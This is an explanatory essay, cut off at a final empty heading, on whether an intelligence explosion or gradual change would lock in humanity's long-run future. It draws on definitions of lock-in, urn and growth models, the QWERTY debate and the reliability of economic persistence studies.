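# Would an intelligence explosion or gradual progress fix humanity's long-run future?

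## What it means for the future to be fixed

Human civilisation is young compared with how long it could last. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and life that had spread into space might last for trillions. Writers on the long-run future disagree about when its course will be settled, if ever. Some think it will stay open until an intelligence explosion and be settled soon afterwards. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI improving AI. Others think slower change, over decades or centuries, could settle the future just as firmly, and some doubt that anything will settle it.

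Part of this dispute is about facts, such as how quickly AI will improve, but part comes from treating an intelligence explosion and the fixing of the future as one event. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill assumes that AI will probably match human abilities within our lifetimes and then drive explosive technological development. He therefore thinks the world might move "quite suddenly" from an open future to one whose course seems clear. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), share most of his views on how durable future institutions could be. But they say superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, does not seem important to their arguments, and they describe a society that grows more stable over hundreds of years with no sharp turning point. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in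 “most important century”*, considers an explosion that ends human control of world events but still leaves billions of years of unpredictable developments ahead. How likely these cases are is a question of evidence, so the definitions should allow both for a future that becomes fixed without an explosion and for an explosion that leaves the future unfixed.

### Defining lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out and much less afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes keep a non-trivial probability. The outcomes that keep a non-trivial probability are the reachable futures at that time. Suppose four forms of world government each have a 25% chance of prevailing in the long run, and a treaty then raises the chance of one of them to 97%. The treaty has locked in the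 form of government, but it may not have locked in anything else, because lock-in always concerns a particular feature.

Finnveden and colleagues mean the uncertainty of an extremely well-informed observer, not simply that of people alive at the time. This observer has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats the weather or the exact DNA of future people as random. The definition separates events that fix the future from discoveries about where it was already heading. If scholars proved tomorrow that humanity had been heading for one outcome all along, everybody would become less uncertain, but nothing would have locked in.

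Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses a different definition, in which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". This is closer to ordinary usage, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that one has to specify who might make the change and what options they have. That is difficult when the actors include beings designed to dislike certain changes, because it is unclear whether such a being cannot make the change or just doesn't want to.

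Human extinction is the easiest case for both definitions of lock-in. Ord introduced the term while discussing dystopias from which a society cannot recover, but his wording can also cover extinction, because nobody would be left to change anything. On the uncertainty definition, extinction is lock-in because it removes every future with humans in it. But extinction would fix the absence of humans much more firmly than the absence of civilisation. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If all life on Earth died out, he thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos.

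The definitions give different results when a ruler could change course but almost certainly never will. Suppose an immortal dictator with complete control could free everyone tomorrow with a single order, but has almost no chance of ever giving it. Ord's wording seems not to count this society's future as fixed, because one person could easily change it. But change is almost impossible for everyone else, which again raises the question of whose options count. Under the uncertainty definition, the future is fixed because the order is very unlikely. MacAskill regards rulers who could change things but won't as among the central cases of lock-in, though he does not conclude that every dictatorship is locked in. A dictator might later give up power, or change their mind after long reflection, and the future stays partly open as long as those outcomes have a real probability.

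Lock-in can also be defined as reaching a state that persists. MacAskill notes that one could model such a state as an absorbing state of a Markov process, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A state is absorbing if the probability of staying in it is 1. This definition does not cover a society that alternates between boom and bust forever. If boom leads to bust with probability 1 and bust leads to boom with probability 1, neither state is absorbing, yet the society can never leave the cycle. The definition could instead require only that society stay within some region of possible states, but if the region is wide enough, almost anything qualifies, including a pleasant and varied utopia that lasts for thousands of years. The uncertainty definition avoids this problem because it counts the cycles as locked in if they were one possibility among many beforehand and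 are nearly certain afterwards. Ord's definition can give the same answer, provided that the cycle itself counts as a "key aspect" of the future.

So a feature can lock in before it exists. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the creation of superintelligence that does what its makers intend. The outcome could determine much about the long-run future even if the winning country's system of government changes beyond recognition in later centuries. Lock-in can also happen without a ruler. Finnveden and colleagues describe many independent groups sending waves of space settlers in different directions, after which global coordination is permanently impossible.

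They focus mainly on the values of whoever holds power. They define global value lock-in as a situation in which powerful actors could have ended up with many different values, but from some point on they all hold values from a much smaller set, with very little chance that any of them will adopt values from outside it. Lock-in need not last forever. A set of values that prevailed for a billion years, until an encounter with aliens, would count.

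The uncertainty definition also has faults. The people who proposed it admit that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. Both reduce uncertainty by the same amount, so anyone who uses "lock-in" to mean catastrophe must also argue that the thing locked in is bad. The definition is also vague. MacAskill observes that it does not specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so there is no clear boundary between lock-in and weaker kinds of influence. He sees lock-in as just a large amount of predictable path dependence, meaning that the final outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise.

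### Which effects matter in the long run

MacAskill prefers path dependence because he wants to answer an objection. Many people who care about the far future think that the effects of present actions "wash out", meaning that past some date an action makes little or no predictable difference to how good things are. They treat extinction as the exception. To show that there are others, MacAskill says, one needs effects that meet three conditions. They must be path-dependent, so that they could easily have failed to occur had history gone another way. They must be extremely persistent, lasting in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. And they must be predictable in value, so that knowing about them should change one's estimate of how good the distant future will be.

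Each condition rules out some events. An invention that many people were about to make anyway fails on path dependence. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" was contingent enough, but it lasted only 12 years. A missed train can change who meets whom, and so which people are born in every later generation. That effect is contingent and as lasting as any effect could be, but it fails the condition about value because nobody can say whether it makes the distant future better or worse. An event can also count as lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it, without meeting that condition. It could permanently settle some long-run feature without observers being able to tell whether the outcome is good or bad, which is presumably why they restrict their discussion to features that are at least somewhat important.

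This way of thinking also allows for a rough measure. Let V be the value of the long-run future and X everything that happens this century. A standard identity in probability theory splits the total uncertainty about V into two parts:

Var(V) = E[Var(V | X)] + Var(E[V | X])

The first term on the right is the variance we should expect to remain after this century, and the second is the part that the century's events resolve. MacAskill expects the variance to fall by about a third this century, which would make the second term about a third of the total. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is his own estimate, and someone with different views about what makes a future valuable could get a different figure from the same forecast of events.

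### Whether the future is determined already

Nothing that happens from now on can fix a future that is already fixed. Finnveden and colleagues set out five claims about where things stand:

- A: Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within the next million years.
- B: Darwinian pressures will spread intelligent life through the stars and drive it rapidly towards maximal reproductive fitness.
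- C: Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some specific "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- D: The choices of intelligent life will never become predictable, not even for the following thousand years.
- E: Society can stabilise many of its features for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so that the long run depends on what happens early on.

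If extinction, evolution or moral convergence will inevitably determine the long-run outcome, as in claims A to C, the future is basically determined today. An intelligence explosion might bring that outcome sooner, but would not decide it. If D is true, neither an explosion nor gradual change will ever fix much. Either one could fix the future only if something like E is right.

Finnveden and colleagues argue for E, but only as a claim about what will be feasible, and they say little about how likely people are to do it. They allow that the world could tend strongly towards one of the other endpoints even if stability is feasible, and they think one could reasonably argue that A, B or C is probable. They consider D unlikely, partly because even a small yearly chance of entering a permanent state adds up over long periods. If that chance is a fixed probability p, the probability that society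 is still open after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With p at one in ten thousand, it falls to a half after about 7,000 years and to less than one in ten thousand after 100,000.

The obvious objection is that p might not be constant. If it declines fast enough, a society has a decent probability of staying open forever. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if many stable states are fairly likely now and later become permanently very unlikely, something must have stabilised to keep society out of them. This is a good reply, but it only narrowly succeeds, because a world that has locked in nothing except its own openness is very different from one with a fixed religion or a permanent ruler. Many defenders of D would be content with such an open world.

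Karnofsky describes three possible futures. In the first, a government or coalition chooses what to lock in. In the second, continued competition between societies makes the outcome predictable without anybody choosing it, by filling the galaxy with whichever beings are the most productive and aggressive. In the third, there is true dynamism, perhaps because people took deliberate steps to preserve it. The second future looks like claim B, but it belongs under E if events this century determine whether competition takes over. Karnofsky adds that even if dynamism won, establishing it could be the most important development of all time, because one of the other futures could have prevailed instead.

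### AGI, intelligence explosion and singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden and colleagues adopt this demanding standard. They do not claim that very stable institutions would be possible as soon as AGI arrived, because the right kind of AI could take longer to develop. They also think that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough to make such institutions possible.

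The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. That condition appears in the longer quotation in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

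Good does not explain why each improvement should make the next one at least as easy. Otherwise, progress might become very slow even as the machines get better. He also does not argue that the result would be permanent, so the claim that an intelligence explosion would fix the future needs a separate defence.

Singularity is an older and looser word. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and existing models of the world must be discarded. He traced the word to a 1950s conversation in which John von Neumann, as paraphrased by Stanislaw Ulam, spoke of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity". Vinge thought that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, so the word has been used for both gradual progress and an intelligence explosion. It also seems to conflict with the idea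 of lock-in, because people cannot predict what lies beyond Vinge's singularity, while lock-in reduces uncertainty. The two are compatible only because people before the event may be unable to see past it even though a far better-informed observer would find that few outcomes remained. Vinge held that the singularity was inevitable if it was possible at all, but that humans still had some freedom to set its initial conditions. He therefore thought the event was close to certain and its outcome path-dependent.

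Gradual progress means technological change spread over many decades or centuries without a runaway phase. It can include the arrival of AGI. For example, AI could reach human level in every task and then improve slowly for two hundred years without an intelligence explosion.

### Fast progress without a jump

Gradual progress in this sense is easy to confuse with continuous progress, which can be much faster. Researchers often debate whether the transition to AGI will be continuous, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates that issue from speed. Progress is discontinuous if AI's capability, or its rate of improvement, suddenly jumps. It is fast if capability rises steeply enough, with or without a jump. Guns improved continuously from the arquebus to the musket to the rifle, even though the pace of improvement rose sharply during the industrial revolution. Nuclear weapons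 were a discontinuous advance, because a chain reaction does not occur at all until many separate breakthroughs are combined.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano defends the continuous view. He expects AI that can make the economy grow by 50% in a year to arrive before AI that can double it in a year, probably some years earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing in 2008, expected a break. He argued that when an AI rewrites its own methods of thinking, the process should either fizzle out or run away, since only a very exact law of diminishing returns would produce a smooth, moderate rise. He illustrated this with the equation dy/dt = e^y, which he said he did not mean literally. Even in this extreme case, the solution, y = −ln(c − t), is continuous until it goes to infinity at the finite time c.

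According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, people who expect continuous progress and people who expect a discontinuity disagree mainly about what happens before AI reaches human level. Both expect very rapid progress after that. If AI speeds up research before it reaches human level, the whole transition may come sooner on the continuous view, other things being equal. So a continuous takeoff that lasts a few years is still an intelligence explosion, and evidence that progress will be smooth doesn't count as evidence that it will be slow.

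### Four readings of "main route"

Someone who calls an intelligence explosion the main route to a fixed future might mean that it will come first. This is hard to check, because there may be no particular year in which lock-in happens, and so no clear answer to whether it came before some other event. Finnveden and colleagues, for example, describe a dominant group that first secures itself for a few decades, then extends this to a few hundred years as it grows surer of its values.

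The claim might instead be about probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an explosion fixes the future, a 10% chance that slower change does, and a 40% chance that nothing does. The explosion then accounts for five-sixths of the probability that the future becomes fixed. But this understates what slower change can do, because in many of the cases where an explosion fixes the future first, slower change might have fixed it a few centuries later.

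A much stronger claim is that an explosion is necessary to fix the future. The invented figures above are inconsistent with it, since they include a 10% chance that the future is fixed by slower means. One realistic way to fix the future without an explosion is enough to refute the claim, even if an explosion is much more likely to fix it. Evidence that an explosion is likely therefore doesn't show that one is necessary.

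The claim might instead be about which future results. An explosion could be the period when the future becomes fixed, while other things determine which future that is. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an explosion as a time when humanity meets many "forks in the road" faster than its institutions can handle, some of them before there is any trustworthy superintelligence to help. On that picture, the choices made at the forks do much to determine which future results. Some of the choices that matter may even be very old. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the long-run future, because their constitution has carried certain liberal values through more than two centuries. If the United States reached superintelligence first and built lasting institutions on those values, the explosion would have fixed in place a choice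 made in the eighteenth century.

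## Why path dependence and accelerating growth are different things

Path dependence can occur without accelerating growth. In MacAskill's example, the American founders' influence did not need an intelligence explosion to last this long. Growth can also accelerate without path dependence, since an economy can grow faster and faster towards an end it would have reached anyway. The two are easy to confuse because both involve positive feedback, where having more of something makes it easier to get more still. But in accelerating growth the feedback acts on a total, such as an economy's output, while in a path-dependent process it acts on the competition between alternatives, so that an option that gets ahead becomes more likely to win the next adopter.

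Small mathematical models can make this difference exact, given some measure of how much is settled. The variance identity behind MacAskill's estimate supplies one. Let V now be the final outcome, whatever it is, and let X be the early events. The settled fraction is

S = Var(E[V | X]) / Var(V) = 1 − E[Var(V | X)] / Var(V)

This is the fraction of the original variance that an observer can expect to eliminate by learning how the early events turned out. It is 0 if those events make no difference to the forecast and 1 if they leave nothing uncertain.

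### An urn that settles without speeding up

Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat this forever. The mathematician George Pólya used this scheme to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things. The share of red balls always converges to a limit, but Pemantle (2007) stresses in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the limit is itself random. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the urn is as likely to end up about 93% red as about half red.

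The settled fraction has a simple formula here. If k of the first n draws are red, the urn holds k + 1 red balls out of n + 2. The expected final share equals the current share, because a colour with share p gets the next ball with probability p, which leaves its expected share at p. So the numerator of S is the variance of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Every value of k from 0 to n is equally likely, which gives k a variance of n(n + 2)/12 and the current share a variance of n/(12(n + 2)). The final share is uniform, so its variance is 1/12. Dividing one by the other gives

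S = n / (n + 2)

The first draw settles a third of the variance in the final share, as much as MacAskill expects this century to settle. Two draws settle half, 18 settle 90% and 198 settle 99%. Meanwhile, the urn's percentage growth slows, from 50% on the first draw to 5% on the nineteenth. The final share would have the same distribution whether someone drew a thousand balls a second or one a century.

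These figures are averages, and in a particular run the remaining variance can rise. After three red draws, 68% of the variance has gone. If the fourth draw is blue, the figure drops to 62%, because that unexpected draw makes the final share harder to predict.

The early draws matter so much because the urn starts nearly empty. According to a theorem in *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023), their effect depends on the number of balls at the start, N, divided by the number added at each draw, Δ. After n draws, the settled fraction is n/(n + N/Δ). If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and gains one at each draw, the first draw settles only 1% and it takes 100 draws to settle half. If it starts with one ball of each colour and gains ten at each draw, the first draw settles 83%. So a large addition to a small stock can settle most of the outcome in a single draw, however slowly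 the draws come.

### Increasing returns and the QWERTY keyboard

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) studied a similar process in markets. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* considers technologies with increasing returns, meaning that each one becomes more rewarding to adopt as more people adopt it. Increasing returns differ from accelerating growth because they concern the payoff to the next adopter, and nothing in Arthur's model depends on how quickly adopters arrive.

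Suppose buyers arrive in random order, half preferring technology A and half preferring B. Suppose also that returns are increasing, so each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, and a lead of ten users is enough to outweigh anybody's taste. Until one technology is ten users ahead, buyers follow their own preferences, and each purchase is equally likely to move the lead toward A or B. After that, everybody buys the leading technology. Each technology has an even chance of winning, and the contest lasts for 100 buyers on average. With diminishing returns, buyers switch to whichever technology has fallen far enough behind, so the market splits evenly in the long run regardless of who came first. Constant returns also lead to an even split.

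Increasing returns do not always produce path dependence. Arthur points out that if all buyers have the same taste, the technology the first buyer prefers takes the whole market, and anyone who knew that taste could have predicted the outcome. If the gains from further adoption eventually run out, two competing technologies may share the market.

The most famous real example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that its dominance came from events in the 1880s and 1890s that had little to do with its merits. Christopher Sholes had rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs had no typebars, so they did not need the layout. Some used a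 keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

But touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, adapted from the start to Remington's keyboard. Typists then had a reason to learn the layout most machines used, which in turn gave firms a reason to buy machines with that layout. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's keys was getting cheaper, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well. David compared this with a generalised Pólya urn in which the feedback is strong enough for one colour's share to approach 100%. He also thought the industry had standardised on "the wrong system", since a later layout patented by August Dvorak seemed much faster. He added that one story could not establish how much of the world works this way.

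*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. Much of the case against QWERTY rested on a US Navy experiment from the 1940s, which the two economists criticize in a popular article, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards and reported a 75% gain in speed, against 28% for 18 typists who had more training on QWERTY. But the experimenters compared the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the QWERTY group. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself. In a more careful test for the General Services Administration in the 1950s, ten typists took well over 25 days, at four hours a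 day, to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had further training on QWERTY.

This is strong evidence against the claim that the market chose badly, but weaker evidence against path dependence. In Arthur's simplest example, drivers on an island may use either side of the road. Chance decides which side wins, and neither is better. If QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative", as Liebowitz and Margolis conclude, then its quality doesn't explain why it beat the alternatives. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product.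 That result doesn't show how people settle on one of two equally good products.

Liebowitz and Margolis question whether QWERTY won by chance. In accounts like David's, QWERTY had a lucky early lead, and in the popular version this lead came from an 1888 typing contest that the world's only touch typist happened to win on a Remington. But such contests were common, and other machines had touch typists too. In 1889 a typist reached 142 words per minute over five minutes on a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different layout. Since QWERTY faced real competition, perhaps it won because it was at least slightly better for the people choosing between machines.

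The urn shows why this is so hard to resolve. Pemantle explains that its draws have exactly the same probabilities as flips of a coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand. Watching n flips removes n/(n + 2) of a person's uncertainty about the coin's bias, and watching n draws removes the same fraction of their uncertainty about the urn's final share. But the draws create the final share, while the flips only reveal a bias that was already set. David treats the typewriter sales of the 1890s as draws from an urn, while Liebowitz and Margolis treat them more like flips of a coin that was biased towards QWERTY all along. Nobody can tell from sales figures which account is right, so both sides end up arguing about typing tests.

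Restarting the process would distinguish the coin from the urn, since the same coin would keep its bias but a new urn would probably settle at a different fraction. We can rarely restart history. QWERTY's success in other countries was not a series of independent restarts, because people there could already see which keyboard had won in America. The settled fraction therefore measures lock-in only for the extremely well-informed observer described by Finnveden and colleagues, who would already know the coin's bias but would have to wait to see where the urn settled.

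### Growth that accelerates towards the same end

Now take a single economy of size x that obeys the equation dx/dt = x². Its percentage growth rate is x itself, so the rate rises as the economy grows. This is superexponential growth. The solution from a starting size x₀ is

x(t) = 1 / (1/x₀ − t)

An economy that starts at size 1 takes half a unit of time to double, then a quarter of a unit to double again, then an eighth, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time, so its size goes to infinity at t = 1. If the economy starts at 0.9 instead, the only effect is to move the whole growth curve later by 0.11, so its size goes to infinity at t = 1.11.

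No real economy becomes infinite, so a more realistic model adds a ceiling. Under dx/dt = x²(1 − x/1000), growth speeds up for most of the rise and then levels off at 1,000. Every economy that starts between zero and the ceiling ends there, so the final size has zero variance and early events don't affect it. They do affect when the economy gets there, and a delay of 0.11 could matter a great deal to anybody alive at the time.

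Some people think technology as a whole works like this. Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development doesn't stop. Another version of the entry refers only to "important basic" capabilities, which is easier to believe because a civilisation might never build some devices that are possible but useless. In either version, every path leads to the same final stock of technology, which writers call technological maturity. Two civilisations could invent spacecraft and antibiotics in opposite orders, and one could take a century while the other took ten thousand years, but both would end up with the same technologies.

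The conjecture applies only if technological development continues, and that could itself be path-dependent. Extinction would end development, and so might a permanent ban on research, and whether either happens could depend on events that might have gone otherwise. Even if development continues to the end, the conjecture covers only what people can do. Two civilisations with identical technology could have different rulers and want different things. So someone who accepts the conjecture can believe that the final technology is already determined and that nearly everything else about the future is still open.

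### Two rivals under three kinds of growth

Acceleration can make early events matter more when there is somebody to compare with. Take two rivals, which could be countries or companies, with starting sizes of 1 and 0.9. They grow by the same rule and don't affect each other. The ratio of the larger to the smaller depends on the rule:

| Time | Constant absolute growth, dx/dt = 1 | Exponential growth, dx/dt = x | Superexponential growth, dx/dt = x² |
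|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 12.1 |

Under constant absolute growth, the initial gap stays at 0.1 while both rivals grow, so the ratio of leader to follower tends to 1. Under exponential growth, the ratio stays at 1.11. Under superexponential growth, the leader is at 100 when t = 0.99 and the follower is a little above 8. As t approaches 1, the leader goes to infinity while the follower reaches 9.

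The delay between the rivals hardly varies. The follower reaches any given size 0.1 units of time after the leader under constant growth, 0.105 under exponential growth and 0.111 under superexponential growth. But acceleration changes how much the leader can gain during that delay. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, relies on this effect when he argues that a small lead in an intelligence explosion could soon become a decisive one. Whether real rivals would diverge in this way, however, depends on much more than the growth equation.

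Suppose a fair coin decides which of two rivals starts ahead, and the outcome V is one rival's final share of the total. Under constant growth, the toss doesn't matter in the long run, since both shares tend to a half. Under exponential growth, the winner of the toss ends up with 52.6% and the loser with 47.4%, while under superexponential growth the winner gets practically everything. The settled fraction S is 1 after the toss in both of these last two cases, because nothing else is random, but the toss settles 361 times more variance in the superexponential case. Because S is only a fraction, it needs to be read together with Var(V), the amount of variance there was to settle.

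Urns have the same three regimes. Let the chance of drawing a colour be proportional to x^α, where x is the number of balls of that colour. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) collects results showing that the shares become equal if α is between 0 and 1. If α is 1, this is Pólya's urn, and the final shares are random. If α is more than 1, every new ball is eventually the same colour.

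To see why, suppose each colour grows on its own random clock, and a colour with x balls waits 1/x^α units of time on average for the next. When α is above 1, these waits add up to a finite total, so each colour would reach infinity at a finite time, much like the economy that obeys dx/dt = x². The colour that gets there first wins, because its rival still has only finitely many balls. The mathematics of runaway growth and of winner-take-all competition is the same at this point, which helps to explain why people confuse them. But the clocks are only a device for the proof. The urn itself gains one ball per draw, so one colour can take everything while the total grows at a steady pace.

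### Limits, interference and copying

The two rivals in the table have no ceiling. If each grows under dx/dt = x²(1 − x/1000) instead, the leader reaches 900 while the follower is still below 10, and the follower reaches 900 about 0.11 units of time later. Both end at 1,000, and the ratio returns to 1. On this model, an enormous lead is temporary unless the leader uses it to stop the follower from growing or to seize something they both need. The equation leaves out such actions, along with the wars, bad decisions and luck after the start that could reverse the order.

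Above all, the models leave out copying. A follower can buy the leader's products, hire its staff, read its research or steal its designs, and it is usually cheaper to repeat a discovery than to make it. Let x be the leader and y the follower, and suppose that the follower closes the gap at a rate k while also growing by itself:

dy/dt = y² + k(x − y)

With no copying, the leader is about 12 times as large as the follower at t = 0.99. With k = 1 it is 4.3 times as large. With k = 10 the two are within a tenth of a per cent of each other, and the leader does not become twice as large as the follower until it is more than 200,000 times its original size. However large k is, the leader eventually pulls far ahead, because its growth keeps accelerating and the rate of copying doesn't.

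Copying might accelerate too, for instance if the leader invents better tools for studying and reproducing inventions. If k rises in proportion to the leader's size, so that k = cx, the ratio no longer goes to infinity. It tends to 2 when c = 0.5, and to 1 when c is 1 or more. So even with runaway growth, whether a small lead becomes overwhelming depends on how fast copying is relative to growth, which we can't tell from the growth curve alone.

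Copying can undo path dependence in urns as well. In Bernard Friedman's variant, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. In Pemantle's example, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other. That one ball is enough to bring the final share to exactly one half every time, though most people expect it to make no difference.

Even when an early lead in the urn is certain to fade eventually, it can last longer than any civilisation could. If each draw adds nine balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the number of draws has to grow about 32-fold before the expected lead, measured as a share of the urn, falls by half. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the number has to grow by a factor of roughly 10¹⁵⁰.

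## What gradual change has fixed so far

We can calculate how many draws it takes for an early lead in an urn to fade, but we have to measure how long early differences between societies last. Since about 2000, economists have tried to do this in what they call persistence studies. They take something that differed between places long ago and check whether it predicts how those places differ now. If the effects are real, ordinary history can make the present depend on the distant past, even without an intelligence explosion.

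### Four old causes and their modern effects

Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied a system of forced labour under which the Spanish government made more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines from 1573 to 1812. The requirement applied to every community on one side of a boundary and to none on the other. Dell compared the two sides along a stretch in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up do not differ, and where tax and population records from just before 1573 show no difference either. Nearly two centuries after the system ended, households on the side that had sent men consumed about 25% less, and stunted growth among schoolchildren there was about 6 percentage points more common.

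Dell also traced how the effect might have lasted. Spain restricted large private estates in the conscripted districts because they would have competed with the state for labour. Elsewhere, estate owners with secure land and political connections lobbied for roads. After the mita ended, the Peruvian government abolished communal land ownership in the conscripted districts but gave peasants no enforceable titles, and confiscations, revolts and banditry followed. The government broke up the estates in the 1970s, but their roads remain. So the effect outlived both the Spanish Empire and the estates, although nobody was trying to preserve it. A government could presumably undo a good part of the effect by building the missing roads.

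In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) found that fewer women have paid work today where people's ancestors used ploughs. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, so societies that used the plough may have left the fields to men and come to see the home as the place for women. The economists also studied children of immigrants, who share a country's laws and labour market but differ in ancestry. A difference among these children probably came through their parents, though the comparison can't separate upbringing from genes.

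In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth found that German towns that attacked their Jewish residents at the time of the Black Death, between 1348 and 1350, also saw more antisemitic violence between the 1920s and 1945. They treat the medieval pogroms as a sign of local hatred that already existed and then lasted for almost six centuries. Even if they are right, their result is evidence only that the hatred persisted. It doesn't show that anything in 1348 fixed what came later.

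Schulz and colleagues (2019) found that the longer a region spent under the medieval Western Church, the more individualistic its people tend to be today. Their proposed explanation is that the Church broke up extended families.

*Persistence* (2023), a review on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, puts such results on a common scale. For the Church, a difference of one standard deviation in the historical variable predicts a difference of 0.49 standard deviations in the modern outcome. The figure is 0.32 for the plough and 0.11 for the pogroms. The review rates the Church correlation as strong and the pogrom correlation as moderate. It rates the plough correlation as weak because that correlation stops being significant if one assumes the researchers tested just two hypotheses and reported the better one.

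A crude average of the studies in the review suggests that future work will find causal effects of about 0.11 standard deviations. A cause that strong explains only about 1% of the variance in the outcome, whereas the first draw from a two-ball urn explains a third.

### Whether the correlations are real

Even these figures may be too high. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in almost everything, so 200 towns provide far fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence. Kelly (2019) argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that this could explain why persistence studies report such strong results, and Conley and Kelly (2024) developed the argument in a paper with the same title. In one simulation, they scattered 250 imaginary towns across a map and gave each a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". They generated the two separately, so neither could affect the other,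 but made neighbouring towns about as similar as they are in real data. A standard test should find a link between the two in roughly 5% of such runs, but it found one in 38%.

Conley and Kelly then retested 30 published studies, using one leading regression from each. They first added simple controls for geography, such as latitude and world region. In a separate test, they corrected more fully for geographic trends and for similarity between neighbouring places. The table gives the p-values for the four studies above. A p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the historical variable had no effect.

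| Study | Original method | Simple geographical controls | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell (forced labour) | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (plough) | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Voigtländer and Voth (pogroms) | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Schulz and colleagues (Church) | below 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.28 |

With the full correction, only 2 of the 30 studies remained significant at the 5% level, and 2 more at the 10% level. The pogrom study is one of the two at the 10% level. The Church study does worst of the four, though the earlier review had rated its correlation as strong.

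This is much better evidence that the original authors were overconfident than that they were wrong. Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to disprove individual studies, and that an effect may exist even if the data can't estimate it precisely. Their correction usually divides the map into only four large blocks, so an estimate must be about 3.2 times its standard error to count as significant, instead of the usual two. Many real effects would fail that test. Other regressions in the same papers may also hold up better. Dell had already warned that her household survey had little power to support flexible models, and her data on children's heights came from about four times as many districts.

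Voth, who co-wrote the pogrom study, defends the field in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2020). He admits that misattributed causes and selective testing are common, but questions the recent criticisms and concludes that persistence is real. He finds persistence more believable when a study measures the same trait at both dates, as with antisemitism, because parents can pass an attitude directly to their children. He is more doubtful about a study that predicts modern incomes from the technology a region had in 1000 BC, because that technology poorly predicts what the region had in the year 0 or in 1500. Conley and Kelly's results give his doubt some support, since the p-value for that study rises to 0.83 once they add simple geographical controls.

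The two sides have since moved closer on method. *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (Müller and Watson, 2024) showed that very strong dependence between nearby places can produce false positives even after the usual corrections. Voth then helped write software that tests and corrects for the problem. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) describes the software.

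### How quickly old advantages fade

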